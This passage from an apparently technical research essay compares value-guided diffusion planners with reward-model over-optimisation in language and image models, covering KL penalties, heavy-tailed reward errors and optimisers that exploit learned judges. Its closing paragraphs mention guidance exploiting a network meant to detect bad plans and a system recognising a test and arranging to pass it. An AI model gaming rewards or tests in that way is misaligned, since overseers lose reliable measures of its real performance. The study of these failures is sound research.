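Methods with equal $d$ can also do different amounts of harm. In the three-route maze, the best of 50 unguided plans has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the unguided distribution and a real return of 0.95. Guidance at $\omega = 3.75$ has the same divergence but a real return of 0.61. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, because their reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same scores.

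The reinforcement-learning curve is a poor guide to value guidance because reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same predicted return. Exact guidance never needs more than best-of-$n$, because it samples from the tilted distribution, which has the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution of any distribution with the same average prediction. The logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula may therefore reflect how the policy was trained, and there is no reason to expect it in a planner.

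### The trajectory model as a KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, to keep a language model near its original behaviour. Guidance has the same penalty built in. The tilted distribution is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{J}_\phi] - \frac{1}{\omega}\,D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

so choosing a guidance scale amounts to choosing the strength of the penalty. In the language-model experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without a measurable gain in the gold score. Its effect resembled stopping training early.

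*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty on KL divergence from the original system can fail completely if errors in the reward have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur more often than any exponential decay allows. Suppose a reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for $t$ above 1, so its average is 2. Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand increases the average to about 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.01. Doing the same with even larger rewards can make the divergence as small as desired while keeping the average high. If the extreme rewards are all errors, the optimised system does no better than the original.

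This result applies to planning through the maze formula, in which a faulty plan that is $K$ times rarer than ordinary plans and overrated by $\Delta$ takes over at $\omega^* = \ln K/\Delta$. With light tails, such as a Gaussian's, $\ln K$ grows faster than $\Delta$ as faults become more extreme, so the worst outliers need the strongest guidance to take over. With heavy tails, $\Delta$ outgrows $\ln K$ and $\omega^*$ shrinks toward zero, so no guidance scale is safe. The tilted distribution doesn't exist in that case, because the average of $e^{\omega\mathcal{J}_\phi}$ is infinite.

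Value predictions in a planner are unlikely to be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. If the sampler keeps every entry of a plan within a fixed range, a continuous network's predictions are bounded, so they have no heavy tail. But bounded errors can still be large enough for weak guidance to exploit. A plan a million times rarer than ordinary ones becomes as likely as they are at $\omega = 13.8$ if the network overrates it by 1, but at 0.14 if the network overrates it by 100. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about language models, whose inputs are also finite, and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values in a heavy-tailed pattern.

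A planner's designers could check this without a simulator by drawing many unguided plans, recording how often the prediction exceeds each level, and seeing whether $\ln K/\Delta$ falls as the level rises. Kwa and colleagues ran comparable checks on two language reward models. The reward distributions looked approximately normal in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-reward text. Using the best example 1% of the time gave a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests don't cover value networks for plans, which are trained on far less data and take different inputs.

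Light tails still don't guarantee good plans. If each prediction is the real return plus an independent error $e$, the tilting factor splits in two:

$$e^{\omega(R + e)} = e^{\omega R}\, e^{\omega e}$$

Exact guidance then gives the same distribution of real returns as a perfect value function would, and the error only inflates the prediction, as long as the average of $e^{\omega e}$ is finite. Kwa and colleagues state a related theorem, that if errors are independent and light-tailed, real utility can grow without limit as the penalty approaches zero. Their theorem needs the same condition, since an exponentially distributed error with a mean of 2 makes the average of $e^{\omega e}$ infinite when $\omega \geq 0.5$.

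Wall crossings break the independence between error and real return. Their error is at most 2, so it has no long tail, but the plans that contain them have a real return of 0. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal decides whether over-optimisation is merely useless (the weak law) or harmful (the strong law). The three-route maze qualifies this result, because unlimited guidance is harmful there, lowering the real return from 0.10 to 0, although no error is large.

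Kwa and colleagues consider bounding the reward as one remedy. In the three-route maze, a planner could cap predictions at 1, the highest return in the recordings. Crossings and fast routes would then receive the same boost, so crossings would stay about 1% as common as fast routes at any $\omega$, and the real return would approach 0.99. But the cap would remove any incentive to find a plan better than the best recording, and finding such a plan is often the reason for using guidance.

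### Where the comparison fails

A planner has two learned parts that can be wrong, the value function and the diffusion model. With language models, the penalty keeps the system near a model that already writes usable text, but in planning it keeps plans near a diffusion model that produces some impossible ones. In the maze, any chance of crossing a wall gives an infinite KL divergence from the true distribution of recorded trajectories, while crossing every time gives a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the learned model. A perfect value function would remove value exploitation, but impossible plans would remain.

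An impossible plan fails when the system executes it, however high its predicted value, whereas an over-optimised answer from a language model can go on pleasing its readers. Gao and colleagues note that human labellers may choose options that only appear to match what they want. Their synthetic setup leaves out this gap between labels and intentions. A planning benchmark also takes its reward function as given, so it can't show whether that function captures what the designers wanted.

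Replanning limits the damage, because the system may execute only one action before it makes a new plan. Guidance can't move that action's distribution further from its unguided version, in KL divergence, than it moves the distribution of the whole plan. The divergences add up over an episode, though, so 50 decisions at 0.1 nats each come to 5 nats. Guidance also leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged, so setting $\omega$ to zero restores the original planner, whereas reinforcement learning alters the model.

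Researchers with a simulator can easily measure a plan's real return by executing it, whereas Gao and colleagues had to build a stand-in for human judgement. An offline planner in real use may not have a simulator.

### Image models trained on rewards

Image generation resembles both cases because it uses a diffusion model, as the planner does, and learned reward models, as language model training does. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as an action and trains the model's weights to increase a reward for the finished image.

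Black and colleagues give examples of two different kinds of failure. When they rewarded a generator for images that compress badly, it eventually produced pure high-frequency noise. The file size was measured exactly, so the fault lay in the goal, which didn't require a recognisable picture. In another experiment, a vision-language model, which describes images in words, judged whether a picture showed the requested number of animals. The trained generator wrote text resembling the number into the picture, including "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. This judge was wrong about particular images, as a value network is wrong about the plans it overrates. They had no general remedy and picked by hand the last version of each model before it deteriorated.

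On a single prompt, the average aesthetic score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with guidance and 6.63 after this training. Guidance used its recommended settings, so the test doesn't show how much a larger guidance scale would have raised the score.

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage more systematically by training image models on one reward and scoring the results with three other learned measures of image quality. The average of these measures fell in four of five standard training runs. In one run, the score for following instructions about objects rose from 0.63 to 0.94 while average quality dropped to 84% of the original model's. The paper traced part of the problem to a limit on training updates that rarely restrained updates toward high-reward images. Repairing the limit raised quality in all five runs, but four still ended at about the original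 level or below it. The paper acknowledges that the gap between the reward model and true quality remains. Similarly, giving a planner a better sampler does not remove the errors in its value function.

The fifth run shows a problem with having no simulator. When the training reward was a model of human preference, average measured quality rose by 16%, but faces became nearly identical across random seeds and body proportions were distorted. The quality measures were also learned, and they did not detect these faults.

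In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare methods after training each to about the same aesthetic score, roughly 6.0, up from 5.5 for the original model. DDPO was worse than the original on all ten of the other measures they report. Their own method, which rewards human preference only in the middle of denoising and then pulls the image toward the original model's output, was worse on four. Some damage still appeared late in training, at aesthetic scores around 7 and above, and they consider it inevitable.

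### What a planner can teach about larger systems

Planning experiments could also compare methods at equal predicted return, the measure they optimise. The real returns and dynamics errors would then show how much exploitation each method allows, whatever its guidance scale.

A planner is also small enough that an experimenter can separate causes that are hard to isolate in larger systems. The experimenter can replace the learned value function with the true reward, or the diffusion model's plans with feasible ones, and see which change removes the fall in return. It would also take little compute to test whether real return follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ across many guidance scales, and whether the dependence between errors and real returns predicts where return peaks. Lee and colleagues' gap predictor offers a further test of the general worry that optimization will exploit safeguards,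 because guidance appeared to exploit the network meant to detect bad plans.

The numbers from planning experiments won't carry over to language models. A safe guidance scale in a maze depends on the units of return and on how rare the faults are, and neither has a fixed equivalent in a language model. Planning experiments also give no evidence about adversarial Goodhart, such as a system recognising a test and arranging to pass it, because a value gradient steers plans into errors without any aim of its own. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they cautioned that their curves may break down for systems that can.
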